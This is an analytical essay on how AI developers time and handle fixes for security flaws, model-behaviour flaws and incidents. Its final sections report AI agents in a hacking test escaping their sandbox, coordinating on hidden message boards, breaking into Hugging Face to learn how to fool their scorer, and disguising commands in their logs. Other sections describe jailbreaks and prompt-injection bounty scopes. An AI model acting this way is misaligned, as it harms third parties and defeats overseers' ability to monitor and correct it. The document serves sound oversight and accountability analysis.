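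There had been a similar dispute over an earlier flaw in the sandbox, which treated a setting meant to block all connections as permission for all of them. Anthropic fixed that one on 26 November 2025, and it did get a CVE, but only for the software library that contains the sandbox. Guan asked for another that named Claude Code. Anthropic refused because "the root cause is in the library". That is a defensible way to keep a catalogue, but someone who installed Claude Code may never have heard of the library. (SecurityWeek credits the discovery of this earlier flaw to a different researcher, while Lyons says that Guan reported both.)

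At least one other sandbox escape in Anthropic's products does appear in the CVE catalogue. GitLab's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026), dated 21 April 2026, describes the flaw and names Claude Code itself. Since July 2026, Anthropic has had the authority to assign CVE numbers to flaws in its own products, so a missing entry is now more clearly its own choice.

The time to fix is almost meaningless here. Anthropic released the fix three days before Guan reported the flaw, but by then users had been exposed for 162 days. The useful figure would be the time from Anthropic's own discovery to the release, and Anthropic hasn't said when it discovered the flaw. Finding it before an outsider reported it counts in the company's favour, and a fix that no outsider had asked for is better evidence of its usual practice than one made under a deadline. But without the discovery date, outsiders can't tell whether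 the staff took a week or four months, and they have very little reason to ask about a fix released without an announcement.

### Leaks that may be inventions

A chatbot can produce what looks like another customer's private data, and the person who sees it can't tell whether the data are real or the model made them up. Ordinary software mostly doesn't have this problem.

On 29 May 2025, a researcher sent OpenAI an encrypted report of what seemed to be a serious leak. A model that transcribes speech had returned text unrelated to the recording, including a detailed financial analysis of a company in Kazakhstan. The researcher got an automatic acknowledgement that day and wrote again on 10 June, but heard nothing from a human. On 15 July, 47 days after the report, the researcher published a warning without technical details, and OpenAI's security team replied the next morning.

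OpenAI said there had been no leak. When a recording was close to the maximum length of 1,500 seconds, the software could cut it down to nothing. The model then received an empty request and continued from a random fragment of text. The researcher accepted this and apologised. Many figures in the financial analysis were suspiciously round and did not match the company's public filings.

OpenAI also said that a fix was already live. Nobody outside the company knows when it arrived, so it could have taken anywhere from a day to almost seven weeks. The flaw wasn't a vulnerability by the definitions used here, since it gave nobody access to anything that security rules protected. But OpenAI's slow answer was still a failure, because the company couldn't have expected the researcher to work that out alone and could have explained it in an email. An automatic reply would meet a target for acknowledging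 reports, which is a good reason to measure how long it takes to hear from a person.

Uzonyi (2026) reports that during ordinary use, ChatGPT produced what looked like someone else's medical information. According to Uzonyi's summary of Bugcrowd's records, reviewers closed the first report as "not reproducible" and asked for proof of impact, then marked a second report as a duplicate. After a third, OpenAI reopened the case, said that a wider internal review had confirmed an underlying technical problem that arose only in narrow conditions, and gave it the most urgent priority. It paid $2,000 and marked the problem as fixed.

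Uzonyi calls the early rejections a triage failure. The account partly supports this, since OpenAI's first decision that there was nothing to fix was evidently wrong. But it gives no dates for the reports or the fix, so the mistake could have delayed the fix by days or months. The account also contradicts itself on the most important question, whether OpenAI confirmed that the data belonged to another user. According to the abstract it did, but according to a later passage it did not. A high priority and a bounty show that OpenAI found a real defect, but they don't establish whether a patient's records reached a stranger.

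Uzonyi proposes that companies check their internal logs before closing a report of this kind, and treat specific, consistent details as a sign that the data may be real. The 2025 false alarm is a reason not to rely on such details, because the invented financial analysis was also specific, and convincing enough to fool a security researcher. It is also a reason to check the logs, which only the company can do and which would probably have resolved both cases much sooner.

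Triage is easier when a leak comes from ordinary code. On 26 December 2024, the security researcher Sandeep Hodkasia reported that changing a number in a request to Meta's AI chatbot returned another user's prompt and the chatbot's answer. Anyone at Meta could repeat the test. Meta deployed a fix 29 days later, on 24 January 2025, and paid him $10,000, TechCrunch reported that July. A developer that mostly receives reports like this one should respond faster than one that mostly receives reports like Uzonyi's, even if their staff are equally good.

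### An open database and a leaked key

In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including secret keys and users' chats. Wired reported that the researchers couldn't find a proper contact, so they wrote to every DeepSeek email address and LinkedIn profile they could find. Nobody replied, but within about half an hour the database was no longer accessible. Wiz published its findings on 29 January.

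DeepSeek closed a publicly exposed database in about half an hour, one of the fastest known fixes by any AI developer, but it is not known to have replied to the people who reported the problem. The fix was probably simple, since closing a database to the public can take one settings change. Outsiders can learn very little from the speed of the fix about why the database was open or whether anyone else had copied it.

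xAI's case depends heavily on when the count begins. An employee had put a secret key in public code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. The key gave access to private xAI models, including some that had been tuned with data from SpaceX and Tesla. The journalist Brian Krebs reported on 1 May 2025 that GitGuardian, a company that scans for leaked keys, had alerted the employee on 2 March. The key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian wrote to xAI's security team. The team told GitGuardian to file a report on HackerOne, and the code disappeared from GitHub a few hours later.

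xAI removed the code at least 59 days after the warning to the employee, and within hours of the warning to the security team. The longer figure is the better measure of the organisation, even though the security team may not have known about the first warning, because a company is responsible for making sure that a warning to one employee reaches the people who can act on it. Neither warning began on HackerOne, so the first 59 days would have been missing from any average the platform calculated. A leaked key also remains a risk until the company cancels it, even if the code has been taken down.

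Much of Google's delay in fixing one flaw seems to have come from misjudging its severity. The security firm Tracebit reported on 27 June 2025, two days after Google released a command-line version of Gemini, that the tool could be tricked into running hidden commands on a user's computer. By Tracebit's account, Google raised the flaw to its highest severity grade on 23 July and released a fix on 25 July, 28 days after the report but only two days after the change of grade. Unless its programmers had started on the fix earlier, the delay suggests a weakness in assessing reports rather than in repairing flaws.

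### The cases side by side

The table includes three other flaws in OpenAI's products. In July 2024, an engineer pointed out publicly that ChatGPT's Mac app stored conversations without encryption, and OpenAI had fixed the flaw by the time Fortune (2024) covered it three days later. Of the other two, one could have let a malicious prompt extract data from ChatGPT, and the other could have let a single phishing link create an AI agent inside a victim's company. The Hacker News gives the dates when these two were fixed but not when they were reported. A dash in the table marks a missing date.

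| Flaw | Finder | Report | First reply | Fix | Advisory or other public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: unencrypted chats in Mac app | Pedro José Pereira Vieito | 2 July 2024, in public | — | By 5 July 2024 | Finder, 2 July 2024 |
| Meta: other users' prompts | Sandeep Hodkasia | 26 December 2024 | — | 24 January 2025 | Press, July 2025 |
| DeepSeek: open database | Wiz | January 2025 | None known | About 30 minutes later | Finder, 29 January 2025 |
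| xAI: leaked key | GitGuardian | 2 March 2025 to employee, 30 April to security team | 30 April 2025, from security team | Code removed hours later | Press, 1 May 2025 |
| OpenAI: supposed leak in transcriptions | Independent researcher | 29 May 2025 | Automatic the same day, human on 16 July | By 16 July 2025 | Finder, 15 July 2025 |
| Google: hidden commands in Gemini tool | Tracebit | 27 June 2025 | — | 25 July 2025 | Finder, 28 July 2025 |
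| OpenAI: data smuggled out of ChatGPT | Check Point | — | — | 20 February 2026 | Finder, 30 March 2026 |
| Anthropic: Claude Code sandbox | Anthropic, then Aonan Guan | 3 April 2026 | Closed as duplicate, — | Code 27 March, release 31 March 2026 | No CVE or release note; finder, 20 May 2026 |
| OpenAI: rogue workspace agents | Zenity Labs | — | — | 8 June 2026 | Finder, 24 July 2026 |
| OpenAI: access to staff accounts | Hacktron | 25 July 2026 | Within about 14 hours | About 14 hours after report | Discourse, 28 July; finder, 13 September 2026 |
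| OpenAI: apparent medical data in ChatGPT | Adam Uzonyi | 2026, — | Closed as not reproducible, — | 2026, — | Finder, 2026 |

Only four of the eleven cases give a straightforward time from a private report to a fix, and each involves a different developer. From fastest to slowest, the four are DeepSeek, OpenAI, Google and Meta; Anthropic and xAI can't be ranked. This order reflects differences in the repairs more than differences between the companies. DeepSeek had to close off a database and OpenAI had to correct its own login system, while Google had to release a new version of a tool that people install on their computers.

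These cases are also not a representative sample, because a finder is more likely to write about a spectacular break-in or a company that didn't answer than about a routine fix after nine days. Larger developers will have more such stories even if they are no more careless, because they receive more reports. If two companies each mishandle 2% of reports, one that gets 1,000 will mishandle 20 and one that gets 100 will mishandle two. OpenAI has six of the eleven rows, which may reflect ChatGPT's popularity more than OpenAI's security.

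Missing dates can't simply be filled in with an average, because they are unlikely to be missing at random. A company that allows publication only after its own review has some control over which dates appear. Finders also leave out details, and security firms, which use these accounts to advertise their skill, may care less about when they reported a flaw than about how dramatic the attack was. For the two flaws found by Check Point and Zenity Labs, the public learned of the fix 38 and 46 days after it happened, but the time from report to fix is still unknown.

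Comparisons within a single company are more informative. OpenAI fixed the Hacktron flaw within a day, but it left the 2025 report without a human reply for 48 days and initially rejected Uzonyi's report. The problem was easier to recognize in some of these reports than in others, which suggests that OpenAI had trouble with ambiguous reports, although three chosen cases can't show how often this happened or whether it continues. Someone with access to all of OpenAI's reports could test this by checking how often reviewers had to reopen closed reports and how long reporters waited for them to do so.

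### Whose delay counts?

Several of these flaws involved software that passed through more than one organisation. Responsibility becomes harder to assign when a developer publishes a standard and thousands of other companies build on it. Anthropic published such a standard in November 2024, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which lets AI assistants connect to other software and data, such as a company's files or cloud account. An MCP server is the program that connects an assistant to one of these services.

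In November 2026, the security firm Alt Security told Newsweek that it had found dozens of vulnerabilities in software built around MCP. Vendors had released fixes for the five it had identified publicly, but many of those it had reported privately still had no fix, according to *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026). One of the publicly identified flaws, in a server that Amazon's cloud business wrote for its customers, let the researchers bypass some authentication checks in a test account. Amazon confirmed the flaw on 27 October and told customers to update. Another was in Ruflo, an open-source AI platform.

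Anthropic can't release a new version of Amazon's server, and the researchers reported no breach of Anthropic's own systems, although the headline could easily lead a reader to blame Anthropic for the unpatched flaws. Noa Hen, a co-founder of Alt Security, said that the flaws came mainly from how developers had used the protocol, and that no particular AI company was at fault. The time taken to fix these flaws should be attributed to whoever maintains the affected server. The statement that "many are still waiting" doesn't show that those maintainers are slow, because Newsweek didn't say how long ago they received the reports.

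Anthropic would bear more responsibility if the standard encouraged the mistakes. If a standard left password checks optional and 40 of the 50 companies building on it left them out, each company could repair its own server. But changing the standard, or the sample code that everyone copies, would prevent the same mistake in the next 50 servers. A fair measure of the standard owner's response time would run from when someone reported the pattern to it until it published a safer version. The time each company then took to adopt that version would be measured separately.

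People disagree about whether MCP has a problem of this kind. The Register, which published Lyons's article, had also run a story in which researchers blamed a "design flaw" in MCP for putting 200,000 servers at risk and said Anthropic wouldn't take responsibility for it. Hen's view suggests otherwise. Dozens of flaws in servers by different companies are some evidence that the standard is hard to use safely, but hurried programmers also make similar mistakes with well-designed standards. A better test would be whether the same error keeps appearing among teams that followed the official instructions.

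If a developer rejects a report because it considers the behaviour part of the design, there may never be a fix to time. A count of only accepted vulnerabilities would omit the dispute, so rejected reports need a separate column. The distinction also matters for software that Anthropic writes itself. The Register has reported that Anthropic quietly fixed flaws in its own MCP server for Git, a tool that programmers use to track changes to code. Anthropic was the vendor in that case, so it was responsible for any delay.

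Anthropic gave MCP to a foundation under the Linux Foundation in December 2025, and Hen praised the decision. Independent control may well be better for a standard that rival companies use. The transfer also means that a slow fix to the protocol would now formally count against the foundation, even if the flaw dates from the year when Anthropic controlled MCP.

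## Can the same clock be used for flaws in a model's behaviour?

Every MCP flaw involved code that a maintainer could correct, but a flaw in a model's behaviour often has no faulty code behind it, so there may be no single change that counts as the fix and no obvious day to stop the clock. This is awkward because how a developer handles a misbehaving model is much closer to what outsiders worry about than how it handles a bug in its login page.

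### Nothing to patch

A language model produces its answers from billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the answers score well. A model's tendency to flatter people comes from many of these weights, not from a line of code that someone wrote and could delete. The same weights also affect its other behaviour.

In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, far too agreeable, or "sycophantic". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes to its training that had each looked beneficial on their own. One rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI initially thought that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The flaw may therefore not have involved a bug in the code.

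A repair can also miss most of the problem, because a model that no longer answers a forbidden question in one wording may still answer it in another. Software patches can be incomplete too, but a programmer can read the code to work out which inputs it lets through, whereas nobody can list all the requests a model will answer. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that no model generalises perfectly from better training data, so some gap remains, although good defences make it much harder to exploit.

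Repairs can also go too far. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests more often tends to refuse harmless ones that resemble them, such as a question about which cleaning products are unsafe to mix. The developer may hear little about this because many users give up after a refusal.

What counts as a behaviour flaw depends on the developer's stated rules. A developer that forbids very little will have few flaws to fix and could look responsive for that reason alone. A fair comparison would hold every developer to the same list of forbidden behaviours.

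### From new instructions to withdrawal

Developers have several ways to respond, and the fast ones mostly leave the weights alone. The times below are rough.

| Response | What the developer does | Usual time | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed instructions | Edits the standing text that the model reads before each conversation | Hours | Until the text changes; may not reach business customers who write their own |
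| Added filter | Uses a separate program to block some requests or answers | Days to weeks | As long as someone keeps it up to date; weakest on cases unlike its training examples |
| Retraining | Adjusts the weights | Weeks to months | Often longest, but later training can bring the flaw back |
| Rollback | Restores an earlier version | About a day | Until the next update; also restores the earlier version's flaws |
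| Withdrawal | Switches the model off | Hours | Complete while it lasts, but the model itself stays the same |

A correction made by retraining often has to wait for a release, much as software fixes do. OpenAI issued five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly a year, or about one every ten weeks. If they were evenly spaced, a correction finished on a random day would have waited an average of five weeks for the next update.

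Some models have weights that anyone can download. Their developers can publish a better version but can't roll back or withdraw the copies on other people's computers. For those copies, a fast response may protect nobody until users choose to replace the model.

### Four days with a flattering chatbot

OpenAI began to release the sycophantic update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. It watched user feedback and internal signals over the weekend, and by Sunday could see something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users had a partial remedy about two days after the full release and the old model back after about four. This was a quick response on a very large scale, as OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at the time at 500 million people a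 week.

The four days run from the release because no single report started the clock. An earlier start would make OpenAI look worse. Before the launch, some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because its automated tests looked good and the small group of users who had tried it liked it. As with PHP's stalled repair, the most informative period came before the one outsiders would normally measure.

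The effect of the rollback is also unclear. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its release process included no test for it. The rollback removed whatever sycophancy the update had added, but without test results from before and after, nobody outside OpenAI could tell how sycophantic the restored version was. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block future launches, which would do more for users in the long run than a faster rollback.

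### Grok's narrow fix

In late 2025 and early 2026, people on the social network X asked xAI's chatbot Grok to undress real people in photographs, and Grok posted the altered images publicly. Some showed children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

*Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) reports that Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and set a deadline of 9 January. On the day of the deadline, xAI limited image generation to paying users. On 14 January, X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. DW reported that this restriction also applied to paying users. The first restriction came four days after Ofcom contacted X, and the broader one came after nine days.

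Those figures compare well with OpenAI's, but reporters later found that the restrictions often failed. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that nine Reuters journalists gave the Grok chatbot clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, saying that the subjects had not consented. Grok complied in 45 of 55 attempts (82%) between 14 and 16 January, and in 29 of 43 (67%) on 27 and 28 January. The fix had mainly covered Grok's public account on X, where everyone could see the images. That account was no longer producing them on the earlier scale.

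The fall from 82% to 67% is weak evidence of improvement. Reuters did not say that the two batches used the same prompts, and a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten even if nothing had changed. X and xAI did not answer questions about what they had changed. The 67% rate is still damning, since it comes from two weeks after the announced fix. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* reported that The Verge had found another gap.

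Technical difficulty is a poor excuse here, because ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined every time Reuters sent them identical or nearly identical prompts. Vergnolle argues that xAI removed Grok's safeguards or never built them, and cites a report that xAI's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. This is an opinion piece, but the other models' refusals support its claim that xAI could have done much more.

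xAI's bounty excludes model behaviour, so the Grok affair could happen without increasing the company's three-week figure for resolving security reports.

Regulators have been slower than xAI. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) still listed the case as open on 14 October, and the European Commission had not decided its own case by early December. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images remained online. The report is about hosting, so it doesn't prove that Grok was still making new images, but stopping a model from producing harmful images doesn't help the victims of those already published.

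### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters meant to stop people from using it for cyberattacks. On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the model off for everyone.

A reported flaw in the safeguards led to the suspension. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic complained that the order gave no specific reason, but understood it to concern a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later confirmed that the order came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating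 an attack.

Anthropic disputes that this justified a recall. In its tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. The company restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after 19 days. Those 19 days do not measure time to fix, because Anthropic has not said when it received Amazon's report and could not relaunch until the government lifted the order.

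Anthropic reported that a new filter blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, which is more useful to know than a date. However, the company trained the filter against that technique, so even a narrow fix should do well on this test. The filter also flags more harmless requests during routine coding, but Anthropic didn't say how many. An update to a different filter suggests that such errors can be common. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the update cut the number of biology queries that the system passed to a weaker model by about 85%. If the new version still catches everything dangerous, most of the earlier transfers were unnecessary.

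Anthropic now promises to begin preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. A company could keep that promise even if it took a week to confirm a report and never finished the repair.

Anthropic's draft severity scale also makes the clock harder to use. It grades a jailbreak partly by how much it adds to what attackers can already do. Anthropic gives the example of a technique that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious vulnerability disclosed in 2021. The technique would have been serious before other tools could find the flaw, but it scores zero now that every scanner detects Log4Shell. This is a sensible way to decide what to repair first, but it means that a flaw can become less severe because rival models have caught up, even though the model's behaviour hasn't changed. Amazon's finding would probably also score zero under this rule,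 which Anthropic published after the finding had led to Anthropic's newest model being taken off the market.

### What safety bounties pay for

OpenAI's first bug bounty, in April 2023, excluded problems with what its models say. OpenAI argued that these were not discrete bugs that someone could fix directly, and asked people to report them through a feedback form instead. The argument was reasonable, but the exclusion left behaviour flaws outside the process that records when a report arrives and what happens to it.

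The safety bounty that OpenAI opened in March 2026 accepts some flaws in a model's behaviour. It covers attacks in which hidden text hijacks a user's AI agent and makes it leak private data, provided that they work at least half of the time (OpenAI, 2026). It still excludes jailbreaks. Other flaws may qualify if they lead directly to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The second condition comes close to excluding any flaw to which the 2023 objection applies.

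The 50% rule keeps reviewers from spending time on flukes, but it would be a bad test of whether a flaw has been fixed. If a fix cut an attack's success rate from 60% to 40%, a new report of the same attack would no longer qualify, even though the attack would still succeed two thirds as often as before.

Developers run separate contests for the most dangerous subjects. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer all five of its biology safety questions. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for a similar jailbreak of an earlier Claude model. Anthropic's general bounty policy of May 2026 excludes model behaviour and gives a separate email address for reporting it. In that policy, Anthropic promises to acknowledge vulnerability reports within three business days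 but sets no deadline for reports sent to that address. Since the relaunch of Fable 5, Anthropic has also taken reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks through HackerOne.

OpenAI's safety bounty and Anthropic's general policy explain what a finder has to demonstrate, but neither defines when a behaviour flaw counts as resolved. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the existing programmes too narrow. It suggests that developers use the reports to make sure old flaws don't reappear in future models.

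Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, argue that flaw reporting for general-purpose AI lags far behind that for software. They propose standard report forms with rules of conduct for researchers, and broad disclosure programmes that protect researchers legally. They also want shared infrastructure to pass each report to everyone it may affect, since a jailbreak found in one company's model often works on another's.

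That last proposal could solve the problem that no two companies receive the same reports, which has affected every comparison of software vendors so far. If one jailbreak works on five companies' models and all five hear about it on the same day, an outsider can compare their responses. CNAS wants the US government to collect new jailbreak reports centrally, which would also create a record of dates that no developer controls.

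### Counting what still fails

A better end point is the result of a repeated test. When a report arrives, a tester writes a set of prompts that includes the reported wording and many variations on it, in several languages and across all the products that use the model. The tester runs the set before the developer changes anything, then again after 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, on whatever version ordinary users have by then. The failure rate after t days is

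F(t) = forbidden answers on day t / forbidden requests tested

A second set contains legitimate requests of a similar kind, such as changing the colour of a jacket in a photograph. The rate of wrong refusals is

R(t) = legitimate requests refused on day t / legitimate requests tested

These legitimate requests have to be similar to the forbidden ones. If one request in 1,000 involves editing a photograph of a person, a filter that refuses all such edits raises the overall refusal rate by only 0.1 percentage points.

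The "time to first mitigation" makes a narrow fix look better than it is, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model receives 1,000 forbidden requests a day and complies with 80% of them. One in ten uses the reported wording. A filter that blocks only that wording lowers the failure rate from 80% to 72%. Retraining takes 30 days and lowers it to 5%. A broad filter takes two days and lowers it to 2%, but also refuses many legitimate requests.

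| Response | Days to first mitigation | F(7) | F(90) | Forbidden answers in 90 days | R(90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | 1 | 72% | 72% | 64,880 | 1% |
| Retraining | 30 | 80% | 5% | 27,000 | 2% |
| Narrow filter, then retraining | 1 | 72% | 5% | 24,680 | 2% |
| Broad filter | 2 | 2% | 2% | 3,360 | 15% |

If the clock stops at the first mitigation, the developer that installs only a narrow filter is 30 times as fast as the one that retrains, even though its model gives more than twice as many forbidden answers. It also ties with the developer that installs the same filter as a stopgap and then completes the fix. The broad filter has the fewest failures but refuses 15% of legitimate requests. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm being prevented. Most people would accept it to prevent help with biological weapons, but not to prevent mild flattery.

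An analyst who needs a time to fix in days can set a threshold in advance. For example, a flaw might count as fixed from the first test at which F is at most 5%, provided that F stays there in later tests and R has risen by at most two percentage points. Both developers that retrain would then have a time to fix of 30 days. The other two flaws would still be open at day 90, and the analyst could treat them as censored observations, like unpatched software.

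The test set should stay the same between tests, or a change in the prompts could look like a change in the model. Most of it should also stay secret, because a developer could train on the exact prompts and because publishing requests that defeat a model's safeguards is dangerous. A government institute could hold the set and release only the rates.

A small set of test prompts gives only a rough estimate of how often a model fails. If it fails on 10 of 200 prompts, the measured rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 9%, and the range is wider if many of the prompts are near-copies of one another. Even no failures in 200 attempts would be compatible with a true rate of 1.5%. That may be good enough for sycophancy, but testers would need far more attempts if the flaw were helping with a weapon that could kill thousands.

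The test should continue after the developer replaces the model. If the flaw comes back in the next version, the tester should reopen the original case and keep its original report date, because the developer already knew about the flaw.

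## What does the handling of incidents show that fix times do not?

Repeated tests show how often a model could still go wrong, and a flaw is an opening that someone could use. An incident is something that has already happened. In July 2026, for example, some of OpenAI's models broke into another company's servers during a test of their hacking ability. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, makes a similar distinction in its monitor of AI news. Entries such as *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) explain whether an event is an incident or only a hazard, which could lead to harm but hasn't yet.

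Vendors repair many flaws that nobody ever exploits, and an incident can happen without a vulnerability. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents began leaving messages for one another on a server, using a password that OpenAI had given them for installing software. They exploited no vulnerability, so there was nothing to patch and no fix time to record. An outsider can instead measure how OpenAI handled the event.

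| Step | What to date | What to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The first warning, and the day staff understood it | Whether the developer noticed before the victim |
| Containment | The end of the harmful activity | Whether it started again |
| Notice to those affected | The day each victim heard | Whether the developer looked for all of them |
| Notice to authorities | The first report to police or a regulator | Whether the law required it |
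| Public account | The first statement and each correction | What the first statement left out |
| Outside investigation | Its start, its end and the period it covered | Who set the scope and who could delete passages |
| Completed remedies | The day each promised change took effect | Whether an outsider confirmed it |

Who disclosed an incident first also matters, because a developer that announces an incident before anyone else knows of it has chosen to disclose it, while one that confirms a journalist's story may have had no choice.

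Dates alone don't explain an incident. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue that existing reporting relies largely on public data, which lack some of the most useful evidence, such as an agent's browser history or its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works). The developer usually holds that evidence.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit vulnerabilities. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an environment meant to have no internet access, and had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. The agents could install software only through Artifactory, a JFrog program that OpenAI ran on its own servers. Some tasks turned out to be impossible,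 so agents looked for ways to cheat and got out of the sandbox through Artifactory.

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The last column shows who first told the public.

| Date in 2026 | Event | First public source |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory, and an internal team sees some of this at about the same time | OpenAI, in detail in August |
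| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the test, and the on-call team lets it continue | OpenAI, August |
| 5–6 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of Artifactory, and rebuild it | OpenAI, August |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again by another route | OpenAI, 21 July, without the date |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, 16 July, without knowing whose agents they were |
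| 19 July | OpenAI gets an alert about its own systems and starts to stop the test | Reuters, 25 July |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in and tells Hugging Face | Reuters, 25 July |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | OpenAI, 21 July |

Hugging Face detected the intruder without OpenAI's help. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection to "earlier this week". Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it, which points to detection on Saturday 11 July. Both accounts could be right if software flagged the attack at the weekend and staff acted on Monday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day, which suggests that something like this happened.

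By 16 July, Hugging Face had closed the flaws that let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the break-in to law enforcement. It also advised users to replace their access tokens. It did all this within three days of the end of the attack, without knowing who was behind it.

How fast OpenAI responded depends on when the count begins. It told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection and told the public a day later, which is very fast. But those disclosures came nine and ten days after the break-in began. As with xAI's leaked key, the longer figures are more informative about the organisation because they include the time when OpenAI didn't know what its own agents were doing.

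### A quick repair that missed the point

OpenAI had three warnings before the break-in, and its response to the last would have looked excellent on any measure of patching speed. Staff opened a security incident on the evening of 5 July and about five and a half hours later had a rebuilt Artifactory running with the known route to administrator access blocked. They reported the vulnerability to JFrog the next day. The cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

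About 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, agents got back on the internet through a different vulnerability, and they soon set up a new message board by a different method. OpenAI had fixed the earlier vulnerability but had not dealt with agents working together to look for more. According to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped that the message board existed or why it mattered, although responders had already seen it on 27 June.

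The response to the alert of 19 July was also quick by ordinary standards, but slow for a test in which hundreds of agents were working at once. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began to stop the test at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. They also took over the machine beneath their sandbox, using a publicly known Linux flaw that OpenAI had not yet patched there.

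The later remedies show why a completion date needs checking. OpenAI removed Artifactory from the agents' environment on 20 July. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work had stopped on the research model behind most of the attack and on closely related models. On 29 July, someone found another version from the same family still running. An outsider who had accepted the first date would have been wrong by six days, though the mistake is forgivable in a large company.

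### Who told the public what

OpenAI's first statement was mostly accurate but incomplete. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described a "highly isolated environment" and wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The statement left out that agents had escaped from the environment before, and that the alert came six days after the attack ended.

Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) revealed the delay on 25 July. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the story contained "several inaccuracies" but didn't respond when Reuters asked what they were. A month later, OpenAI's own dates confirmed the story's main claim but differed on one detail. Reuters reported that the companies first communicated around 20 July, whereas OpenAI had written to Hugging Face on 17 July, though only as a customer worried about its own data.

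Hugging Face published a 23-page account on 27 July, and OpenAI added seven bullet points to its statement the next day. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, noted that OpenAI still hadn't given the date it realised its models were responsible. OpenAI did disclose in the bullet points that the agents had also got into four accounts on four other services, which it did not name. Reuters had already reported that one of these services belonged to Modal, a cloud company. Early accounts of a hack at Modal also needed correcting, because the agents had broken into a Modal customer's program, not Modal's platform.

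OpenAI disclosed more in August. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) covers a conference talk in which the company described the early July compromise. In the technical report of 26 August, OpenAI also described the missed warnings and conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

### What METR could and couldn't investigate

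OpenAI also let three outside researchers spend six days at its offices. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and one came from the AI safety group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

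OpenAI had written in July that the models were after the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many agents already knew how to produce the secret code that proved success, but they believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained it. OpenAI apparently had no such check. The motive matters for choosing a remedy, because securing the solutions would stop a model from stealing them but not from trying to fool its grader.

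Some agents also looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions. In roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent disguised at least one command as another. The tampering was small in scale, but it could make an agent's own logs less reliable for dating an incident.

OpenAI cooperated a good deal with the investigators, giving them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and twice inviting them back to address gaps they had pointed out. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. But OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from the published text. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out how narrow that period was.

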